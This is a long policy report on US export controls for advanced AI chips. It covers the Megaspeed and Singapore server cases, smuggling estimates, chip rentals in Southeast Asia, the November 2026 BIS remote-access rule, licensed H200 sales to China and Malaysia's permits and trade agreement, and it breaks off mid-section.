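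The ministry says that companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and that police wanted to know whether the machines then went elsewhere. Police needed records from the countries where the servers started and ended. They asked the American server maker Super Micro for help, and repeatedly asked the US authorities, but got little from either. In February 2026 police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had made false declarations. They found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role, so they warned her and barred her from returning to Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

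Malaysia's trade ministry says it has not cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. It is working with customs officials to find out whether any chips the companies brought in left the country lawfully (Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026)).

The most direct allegation of smuggling comes from Indonesia. Early in 2026, at the FBI's request, Indonesian police searched the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary and found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no GPUs. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) cites an unnamed senior official who said that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had continued to China, possibly by private jet. The empty racks are consistent with this account, but also with a project that stalled before the chips arrived. Private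 jets seem implausible as the main method. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so a thousand of them would weigh 130 tonnes, more than a private jet can carry in dozens of flights, though smugglers could reduce the weight by removing the chips from the servers. The allegation also rests on one anonymous official's account, and the largest orders in Megaspeed's own records belong to its Malaysian subsidiary.

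Bloomberg's report about Shanghai is potentially stronger evidence because it places chips in China. It says that two Chinese companies installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, in a data centre there linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. If so, somebody got the chips past the controls. Her link to the data centre is a reason to check whether they came from Megaspeed, but chips also reach China through many dealers unconnected to her.

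On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed, Apex and five other firms to the Entity List. It will presume denial of applications for licences to sell to them. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that any had happened. BIS can list a company on that basis, which is much easier than proving a crime in court. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", denied diverting any chips and said it would use every legal means to defend itself (Liang (2026), in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*).

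### The 917 servers belong to another case

On 13 November 2026 Singapore charged a company executive over 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips. Many news reports covered the case alongside Megaspeed, but the charges concern other firms. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* calls the servers smuggled. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), Superphi and NJ Global Financial bought them from Aperia International in 41 transactions. The accused man was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial, and he faces one charge for each transaction.

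Prosecutors say he had reason to believe that Aperia had obtained the servers by fraud. They had already charged Aperia, two sister companies and a firm called Luxuriate Your Life. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips case* (2026) reports that three Aperia executives are accused of telling Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the final user of the servers. In all, five people and six companies face charges, but Megaspeed is not among them.

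Singapore charges these people with fraud because it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its prosecutors must prove that a buyer lied to a seller, which they can do without finding the machines. A conviction would therefore show that somebody hid the real customer, but not who or where that customer was.

### Jensen Huang's resignation

Megaspeed became famous because one of its executives had an affair with Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia since co-founding it. He resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 after admitting to the affair, as Reuters reported in The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Some American officials suspected the executive, Alice Huang, of links to Chinese espionage. Nvidia made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and appointed its first board chairman (The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen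 Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026)).

Nobody has publicly proved the espionage claim. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two sources who said she probably passed on information and was not a trained spy. American agencies were still trying to work out her relationship with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing rejects the allegation, and Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said prosecutors found no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Jensen Huang (Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026)), though Nvidia has received a subpoena.

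The affair matters to chip policy mainly because Washington acted so soon after it became public. American officials had inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 but did not put it on the Entity List until seventeen months later, eleven days after the resignation. BIS announced its new rule on five countries within the same two weeks. The facts about where the chips were had hardly changed since the inspection, so the scandal probably explains the timing better than any new discovery.

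| Claim | Where it stood in early December 2026 | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed signed large contracts with Alibaba's subsidiary | In company records that Reuters obtained; deliveries unconfirmed | Alibaba says Apex never broke US export rules |
| Megaspeed sent chips on to China | Alleged by an unnamed official; under investigation; no charges against Megaspeed reported | Megaspeed says its business is "legitimate and lawful" |
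| Dealers in Singapore lied about who would use servers | Charged, against firms other than Megaspeed | For the courts to decide |
| Alice Huang spied for China | Suspected by some US officials; unproven | Beijing denies it |
| Nvidia or Jensen Huang committed a crime | No evidence found, according to the Attorney General | Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 |

Megaspeed says that Alice Huang left the company in August 2025. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Megaspeed, in its first statement after the scandal, said it took its duty to comply with American export law "extremely seriously". The company has also announced an audit of its restricted GPUs, which could settle many questions if outsiders were able to check it against the machines.

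### Smuggling cases in American courts

Chip smuggling does take place, whatever happened at Megaspeed. According to the Commerce and Justice departments, 17 defendants in six investigations have been charged since President Trump returned to office, in cases involving billions of dollars' worth of chips.

Most of that value comes from one case. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Super Micro and two other men. They alleged that the men had arranged sales of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The indictment also alleges that the group set up dummy servers to show inspectors while the real ones were elsewhere. Super Micro itself was not a defendant.

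Smaller cases involved other methods. The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips with false paperwork. This is among the few cases where a defendant's guilt is settled. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with sending 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, using a company that called itself a property business.

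In the typical case, an intermediary with a plausible reason to own AI servers orders them, and the chips go first to a country that needs no American licence and then on to China. Prosecutors see only the schemes that somebody reported or that went wrong, so the cases are weak evidence of how many chips get through.

### How many chips get through

The best-known estimate of the smuggling comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They put the number of advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. They inferred this from public evidence, such as press reports about smuggling networks and Chinese resellers, because no direct count exists, and the range is wide because that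 evidence was thin.

If the median of 140,000 chips is right and each was about as powerful as an H100, one year's smuggling would equal 0.7% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. But it would equal about a seventh of China's compute, since Europe 2031 estimates China's share of the world total at about 5%, or around a million H100-equivalents.

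Megaspeed alone has reportedly bought about as many GPUs since 2023 as the median estimate for all smuggling to China in 2024. If most of its chips went to China, smuggling was probably nearer the top of the estimated range than the middle. If they stayed in Southeast Asian data centres and served Chinese customers from there, they do not belong in a smuggling estimate, and Chinese customers got more computing power through lawful access than through smuggling.

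### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

There is good evidence that Chinese companies rent a great deal of compute outside China, in part because the companies had no need to hide the rentals. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was working with a cloud company called Aolani on a cluster of about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. ByteDance would be able to use the chips without importing any into China. A B200 is more than twice as powerful as an H100, so this one project would exceed the Diffusion Rule's default limit for all of Malaysia.

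Smaller developers also rent chips. In November 2025 the same newspaper traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips from Aivres, Megaspeed's supplier, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. Indosat's customer for the chips was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. Each sale in that chain could be legal because an Indonesian company owned the chips.

Some customers have carried their data abroad instead of sending it over the internet. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of training data, and built their models on rented servers there. Sending that much data online would have taken months. The engineers only had to bring home the finished models, and a model's weights fit easily on one drive.

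Reuters reports that while BIS left the Diffusion Rule unenforced and unreplaced, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. Renting has drawbacks for these companies. An American rule or a nervous data centre owner can end the arrangement, the customer does not learn how to build such a data centre, and companies may hesitate to send sensitive data abroad. But a developer that can rent 36,000 of the best chips has little reason to pay a smuggler's premium for a few hundred, so rented compute has plausibly helped Chinese developers more than smuggled chips have.

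### What inspectors and location checks can find

Sales records are the easiest evidence to obtain and to falsify. If a buyer lies about the final user, as prosecutors say Aperia did, the supplier's records will be wrong. Even accurate records can mislead, because companies often pay for goods in one country and receive them in another. A Singaporean minister told parliament in February 2025 that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of the company's revenue, and that the rest of what Nvidia billed there never entered the country.

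Physical inspections work better, and inspectors only need to check a sample. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 servers at a site are missing. An inspector who picks 30 entries from the inventory at random and asks to see those machines has a 96% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9³⁰). This works only if the inspector chooses the entries, reads serial numbers from the chips themselves and gives little warning. Dummy servers can fool an inspector who only counts boxes. An inspection also shows only what is there that day, and BIS needs the host's consent to hold one. Singapore's ministry called the June 2025 check at Megaspeed "voluntary".

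The timing check that BIS suggested in the Diffusion Rule could also locate a chip. A trusted server nearby sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometres and cannot be in China. A reply from Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can only add delay, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is. To fake the location, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and have another machine in Malaysia answer in its place.

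Such a check would have answered the main question about Megaspeed in an afternoon, but it would not have shown who was using the chips. A GPU in Johor that trains a model for a company in Hangzhou would pass every time, because it is where it should be. Only checks on the cloud company's customers could reveal that client. The timing check also cannot locate a chip that has no internet connection, though a chip that suddenly stops responding gives an inspector a good reason to visit.

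The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks and oblige exporters to tell BIS if they learned that chips had moved elsewhere. Nvidia has argued against building remote "kill switches" and back doors into its products because hackers could exploit them, but location checks don't require giving anyone the power to turn a chip off. In November 2026 the Act's supporters were still hoping to pass it as part of the defence bill.

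## The US rule of November 2026 on five countries and on remote access

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could lawfully rent as much American computing power in Southeast Asia as it could pay for. On 19 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for that business under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. This interim final rule binds companies at once, but BIS can still revise it after public comments, due by 19 January 2027. It has two licence requirements, the first of which covers chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The second covers chips for data centres in any foreign country that supply a significant volume of compute to companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau, which in practice mostly means Chinese companies.

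### Renting and buying before the rule

For almost eighteen years, American export law treated renting out a computer differently from shipping one. BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On this view, an export happens when hardware or code moves to another country, and a customer who logs in from Shanghai and gets back only results has received neither. A data centre in Jakarta could therefore rent thousands of Nvidia chips to a Chinese laboratory that would have needed a licence to import any of them.

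Selling chips to a Chinese company's foreign branch had required a licence since November 2023, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put that requirement in doubt when it decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's law-firm note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) describes the resulting confusion in the industry. On 31 May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explained that its promise of non-enforcement covered only buyers with no parent company in a D:5 country or Macau.

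The May guidance did not restrict renting chips. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy 1,000 H100s for its subsidiary in Singapore, but it could rent the same chips from a Singaporean owner without one. Nvidia is not allowed to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, so renting was the only lawful way for a Chinese developer to use them without US government approval.

The November rule calls the new control a "logical extension" of the old ones. That is reasonable as policy but legally awkward, because BIS had twice told companies that its rules did not cover this activity. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects with Chinese remote customers. Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion have reason to contest those assertions.

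### Licences for five countries

BIS picked the five countries because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The requirement covers advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

Buyers based in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from the licence requirement. The exemption requires monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Microsoft can therefore keep adding chips to a data centre in Singapore while a Singaporean competitor waits for a licence. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) calls this a two-tier operating environment.

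The exemption is narrower than the Diffusion Rule's, which let companies from eighteen allied countries and territories buy without a licence. A Japanese company can equip a data centre in Tokyo without a licence but now needs one for a data centre in Singapore. The new exemption is looser for American companies. The Diffusion Rule let them place no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country, while the new exemption only requires them to file reports.

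American prosecutors can reach American buyers wherever they build, which is a reason to trust those buyers more. But an American address has not been much of a guarantee so far. The company that pleaded guilty in the $160 million smuggling scheme was from Texas, and Aivres, which supplied Megaspeed, is based in California.

The rule also affects chip design. When an advanced manufacturer such as TSMC makes a powerful logic chip, BIS presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip unless the manufacturer or packager can overcome the presumption. The rule gives them fewer ways to do so when the designer is from a country that faces a licence requirement. A Malaysian or Brazilian firm that designed its own processor to avoid the licence would still have to deal with BIS when it sought a manufacturer.

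### Data centres with Chinese customers

The second requirement applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking.

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). Fewer chips are needed if they are newer. A rack of 72 GB300 chips performs about 180,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2.88 million (180,000 × 16), so it takes five such racks to cross the threshold.

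This is a low limit. A customer with exactly 12 million TPP could perform 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations a second and would need more than four years at full speed to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule began to control model weights. Besides the largest training runs, BIS wants to restrict the running of advanced models that could help with weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

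Morrison Foerster explain that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one whole, so operators cannot avoid it simply by spreading chips across buildings. For example, if an operator has 300 H100s serving Chinese customers at each of three sites, each site supplies 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold. If the sites are linked, their combined 14.2 million TPP exceeds it and the operator needs a licence.

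Chips at unconnected data centres are counted separately, so a Chinese developer could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators without any of them exceeding the threshold. Chips spread out this way would be poorly suited to training a large model, because they would have to exchange data constantly over very fast connections. They would still work well for running a finished model, since a small group of chips can handle each user's request alone.

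The control still applies to a chip after delivery. If a Thai company buys chips for local banks and a year later rents them to a laboratory in Shenzhen above the threshold, that change of use needs a licence, even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. A foreign-made server with even one covered American chip also falls under the control, because the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.

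| Transaction | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| H100s for a Thai-owned data centre with local customers | No licence in practice | Licence |
| H100s for Microsoft in Thailand, with local customers | No licence in practice | No licence, but monthly reports |
| H100s for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | Licence | Licence |
| Chips for an Indian data centre that rents 500 H100s to Chinese companies | No licence in practice | No licence |
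| Chips for an Indian data centre that rents 1,000 H100s to Chinese companies | No licence in practice | Licence |

The American exemption applies only to the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company still needs a licence if its foreign data centre serves Chinese customers above the threshold. G42 in Abu Dhabi apparently needs one under the same conditions. The UAE rule of July 2026 did not specify whether a customer who logs in from abroad counts as an end user, but the new control makes that omission less important. The control covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it apparently does not cover chips that stay in the United States, such as those in a Virginia cluster used by a customer in Hangzhou.

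BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. This is milder than its treatment of Blackwell sales to China, and it lets officials bargain with operators over customers and conditions.

### The exemption for recommender systems and the 90-day deadline

Commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which video or product a user sees next, don't count, because BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat. Garekar gives TikTok's local operations and the Singaporean internet company Sea as examples of beneficiaries.

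Compliance is hard to check because the same processors can do both jobs. A cluster that ranks videos during the day could train a language model at night, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, does both kinds of work. An inspector could confirm that the right number of chips were in the right building without learning how they were used. BIS would need usage records from the operator, or technical monitoring that can distinguish a training run from a stream of small recommendation requests. The exemption also matters for Brazil, where a data centre for ByteDance is under way.

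Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. That may not be long enough, since the Commerce Department took six months to approve G42's first chips, and Nvidia says its licences for China took more than half a year. The rule has a separate 30-day grace period for certain shipments already on their way.

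An operator that misses the deadline and keeps its Chinese customers will "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily switch off machines in Jakarta or Johor, so it threatens to restrict the operator's later chip purchases. The threat works on a cloud company that intends to grow. An operator with 36,000 chips, a multi-year contract and no plans to expand might do better to keep the customer and forgo new chips, although its American suppliers could also stop servicing the machines.

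### Pressure on host governments

BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It could respond by imposing new licence requirements on chips, lowering a country's status in the export control system, or putting companies on the Entity List or under temporary export bans. It also lists import restrictions, which would penalise a country's exporters of unrelated goods, such as clothes or car parts, for the conduct of its data centres.

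The July rule offered the UAE better status for helping the United States, while the November rule threatens governments with worse status if they fail to help. The UAE got its reward after particular acts, but the word "tolerate" in the November rule gives a government little idea of what it has to do. Tolerating might mean refusing American inspectors, or declining to enforce American export controls, as Singapore does.

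### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the National Security Council and the Treasury Department, which also directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

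The wording suggests either that the White House had lost confidence in the Commerce Department or that Commerce did not want the blame. A Reuters account in The Straits Times fits the first explanation better. It describes Commerce as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling, with pressure growing on Secretary Howard Lutnick. The authorship also creates a practical problem for companies, which will be asking BIS staff to interpret a text that other people drafted and to issue licenses under it.

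BIS released the rule the day President Trump left for China. It took effect on 19 November, the day he was due to meet Xi Jinping. Trump has often made technology threats before such meetings. This rule may have had the same purpose, but it is already law. The February deadline and case-by-case licensing still leave him plenty of concessions to offer.

### Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Nvidia

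Two Singaporean ministries replied within hours, saying they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and discussing its scope with American officials. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes the government as saying it did not "condone" companies that use a link with Singapore to get round other countries' laws. The ministries promised to act only against those who break Singapore's own laws, and offered no new enforcement.

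The most useful part of the statement for Singaporean companies is that the government is exploring how to secure "trusted access" for them. Singapore has a decent claim to it, as a founding member of Pax Silica whose police were already investigating chip dealers. An approved-buyer list like the UAE's would be the natural model. Until such an arrangement exists, Garekar expects that data centres in Singapore will have to audit their clients' direct and indirect owners, in case a local company has a Chinese parent.

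In Indonesia the rule affects a known deal. The telecoms company Indosat had about 2,300 Blackwell chips for INF Tech, a developer in Shanghai. Each chip is more than twice as powerful as an H100, so together they have at least 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. Indosat needs a licence by February to keep that customer, and a licence for any further chips, whoever the customer is. Thailand is on the list more because it has been used as a stopover, as in the Florida smuggling case. Its data-centre companies face the same licence requirement as Indonesia's, even if all their customers are Thai.

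Nvidia has also halted shipments to Southeast Asia. This goes beyond the rule, which bans nothing outright, because Nvidia won't ship to buyers there even if they have a licence from BIS. Nvidia has reason to be careful, since it has received a subpoena over Megaspeed, and Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, wrote in November that the company had done nothing to calm worries about its sales to Asian data centres that serve Chinese laboratories.

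### Licensed sales to China itself

While BIS was preparing to restrict Chinese access abroad, it was also approving chip sales to China. On 8 December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the sales. The BIS policy took effect on 15 January 2026 and replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below certain limits.

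The law firm Pillsbury gives the limits as a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, is well under the limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of roughly 20,900, is just under them, and Blackwell chips are far above them.

The policy covers only exports from the United States, though TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. A chip bound for Shanghai must therefore go to the United States first, and *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that it would presumably be subject to a 25% tariff on arrival. The US government collects its share through this tariff. The detour may also have a legal purpose, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

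Once a shipment is in the United States, an independent laboratory has to check its technical capabilities. The Federal Register notice also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States. Buyers must screen their customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and the notice asks applicants to list remote end users from China and seven other places. So BIS asked who was remotely using chips in China ten months before it asked the same about chips in Malaysia.

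The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) published confidential licensing records on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them between December 2025 and May 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report, lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

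The approved chips come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents if each counts as one H100. China had around a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on the Europe 2031 forecasters' estimate of its share. Full delivery would have nearly doubled China's compute and equaled about six years of smuggling at the median estimate for 2024.

Far fewer chips arrived than were approved. The records listed the chips as "approved, not shipped" as of 11 May, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion of revenue in one quarter from H200 and related sales in China. At $25,000 each, that would be just under 100,000 chips. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s there. The analyst Patrick Moorhead blamed the low sales on Beijing, which had not authorised the imports.

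### Can the two policies be reconciled?

BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent to own in China, but a data centre in Jakarta now needs a licence before it can rent 800 chips to Tencent. At first sight, these two decisions seem to contradict each other.

Defenders can answer that the rule was meant to require a licence for rentals as well as sales. Before November, BIS could set limits and conditions on chips that Chinese companies bought, but not on those they rented. Renters also got better hardware, since a Chinese developer could use Blackwell chips in Malaysia while licensed sales stopped at the H200. If the US government wants China to buy limited numbers of older American chips, it has to close off access to newer ones elsewhere, or few customers will buy the old ones. Selling the H200 may also keep Chinese programmers working with Nvidia's software and reduce demand for Huawei's chips.

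The approvals do not look reckless, judging by the numbers. BIS approved about a quarter of what companies requested, as Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein pointed out, and BIS says several agencies take part in each decision.

The quality of the review is harder to defend. The four named buyers are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies and account for 31% of the approved chips, though some joined the list only after BIS had approved their licences. Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) cites Pentagon suspicions of links to the People's Liberation Army. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said the 31% share raised doubts about whether Commerce had done any serious security review. The committee said every Nvidia and AMD application rated the risk of diversion as "low". Nvidia's applications also named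 two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called fake companies and suspected fronts for smuggling. The New York Times found their offices empty. A review that lets such companies through would be a weak basis for judging thousands of cloud customers in Southeast Asia.

A deeper objection is that the United States keeps more control over a rented chip than over a sold one. A host country such as Singapore can inspect the data centre, the operator can keep records and end the contract, and BIS can refuse the next shipment. Chips sold to Tencent sit in Shenzhen, where American inspectors cannot arrive at short notice, and they will keep working for years. If the worry is military use, Washington has been more willing to license the arrangement it can supervise least. The counter-argument is that the H200 is ageing while rented clusters get each new generation, so the loss of control applies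 to chips that matter less every year. This holds for training the most advanced models but is weaker for running them, because a large stock of H200s can serve many users, including military ones.

The combination also makes it awkward for the United States to ask other governments for help. Officials in Jakarta or Bangkok have to explain to local companies why they need American permission to buy chips that might leak to China, when Washington has approved 880,000 chips for delivery there. The approvals do not make smuggling legal or harmless, and Blackwell chips remain off limits to China. But a government threatened with import restrictions for tolerating evasion can fairly ask why Chinese access to H200s in its data centres is a danger when the United States earns revenue from H200 sales to China that it arranges.

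## Malaysia: a host country asked to enforce American export controls

Malaysia had done much of what Washington wanted before BIS put it on the November 2026 list. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for American AI chips that leave or cross its territory. Three months later it signed a trade agreement with a clause on aligning with American export controls, and in 2026 its customs officers twice seized servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. But Malaysia had also become the place where Chinese companies could most easily rent the chips they were not allowed to import.

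### Why data centres went to Johor

Malaysia's data centre industry is centred in Johor, the state at the southern tip of the Malay Peninsula, across a narrow strait from Singapore. Singapore has the region's banks, cloud customers and undersea cables but little spare land or electricity, and it paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022. A site in Johor can serve the same customers with a delay of a few milliseconds, and land and power cost less there.

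American export policy brought Malaysia more business, because Chinese companies that could not import the best chips rented them there instead. Chinese firms also helped build the industry. DayOne, which runs the 473-megawatt Nusajaya site, grew out of the overseas business of GDS, a Chinese data-centre company.

Malaysia approved RM1.25 billion of data-centre investment in 2021 and RM95.8 billion (about $23 billion) in the first half of 2026, when it made up 44% of all approved investment (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa 2026) gives RM123.5 billion for the first nine months. If the two totals count the same things, approvals fell to about RM28 billion in the third quarter, from an average of RM48 billion a quarter in the first half. The boom may therefore have begun to slow before the Nvidia scandal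 and the new American rule.

Malaysia drew investment from both sides of the US-China rivalry over those nine months. The United States was its largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with around RM38 billion each. These figures appear to cover all industries.

*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, 55 of which were operating in November 2026. Industry sources put working capacity at 1.4 gigawatts and estimate that about half of it serves the Chinese market. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, says the projects' combined maximum demand is about 23.5 gigawatts, more than Peninsular Malaysia's peak electricity demand in most recent years.

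Much of that capacity may never be built. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators sign up for far more electricity than they need so they can fix the price early, because the profit if demand arrives can exceed the penalty if it does not. He said they had reserved about half of such capacity for Chinese clients.

### Permits for chips that leave the country

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American high-performance AI chips or ship them through the country. It used its Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which already covered sensitive technology. The Sun's *Malaysia clarifies rare earth export terms with US under trade deal* describes the stricter measures as part of that summer's tariff talks with Washington. Ten days before they took effect, Bloomberg had reported that the US Commerce Department was drafting a rule to restrict AI chip shipments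 to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia was therefore trying to avoid both higher tariffs and a chip licence requirement.

This permit requirement goes further than the rules in Singapore, where prosecutors have to prove fraud. Malaysian prosecutors only have to show that someone tried to move the chips out of the country without a permit. The phrase "of American origin" has to be read broadly to cover Nvidia's chips, since TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Customs officers have applied the law to servers that arrived from another Asian country, so they apparently judge origin by whose chips are inside.

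The permit requirement applies only to chips leaving Malaysia. Malaysia does not require a licence to import them, and its regulations do not make data centres disclose their end users. Nvidia fills part of this gap by requiring its cloud partners to provide some information about customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. But a partner with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies within that cap, more than six times the number that now triggers an American licence requirement. The permit requirement was aimed at smuggling and did not restrict chip rentals, which were lawful in both Malaysia and the United States at the time.

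### What the trade agreement says

President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, setting the American tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19%. According to the economist Tham Siew Yean in Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs*, 1,711 categories of goods, about 12% of Malaysia's exports to the United States, would be exempt. In return, Malaysia cut its own tariffs and agreed to help arrange about $70 billion of investment in the United States over ten years. It also accepted a section on economic and national security. The full text is in the American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025).

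| Article | What it provides | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1(1) | Malaysia matches American import restrictions on third countries, or agrees a timetable for doing so | "Shall", to address a shared concern |
| 5.2(1) | Malaysia aligns with all American unilateral export controls in force and keeps its companies from undermining them | "Shall", through its domestic regulatory process |
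| 5.2(2) | Malaysia cooperates with a view to restricting dealings with companies on the Entity List and US sanctions lists | "Shall cooperate", consistent with domestic law |
| 5.2(3) | Malaysia considers a system for reviewing foreign investment for security risks | "Shall explore" |
| 5.2(4) | The United States takes Malaysia's cooperation into account when it administers its export controls | "May" |
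| 5.3(3) | The United States ends the agreement if Malaysia signs a new trade deal that jeopardises essential American interests | "May", if consultations fail |

Article 5.2(1) also covers "backfilling", which means selling a sanctioned customer what American companies may no longer sell it. Its wording is much firmer than anything India accepted four months later, when it agreed only to cooperate on export controls. In return, under Article 5.2(4), American officials would be free to take Malaysia's help into account, which they could have done without an agreement.

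Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) described these duties more gently to the public. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) states that Article 5.2 "merely" provides for cooperation on sensitive goods, and that Malaysian law governs how the country carries it out. The article does refer to Malaysia's domestic regulatory process, but MITI's answer leaves out the duty to align with all unilateral American controls. Malaysia must still meet that duty, even if it chooses the procedure for doing so.

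The phrase "in force" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the controls that existed in October 2025 or whatever controls the United States has at any given time. On the second reading, a binding agreement would have obliged Malaysia to align with the November 2026 rule on remote access, and so to police its data centres' Chinese customers under its own law.

### Whether the agreement is in force

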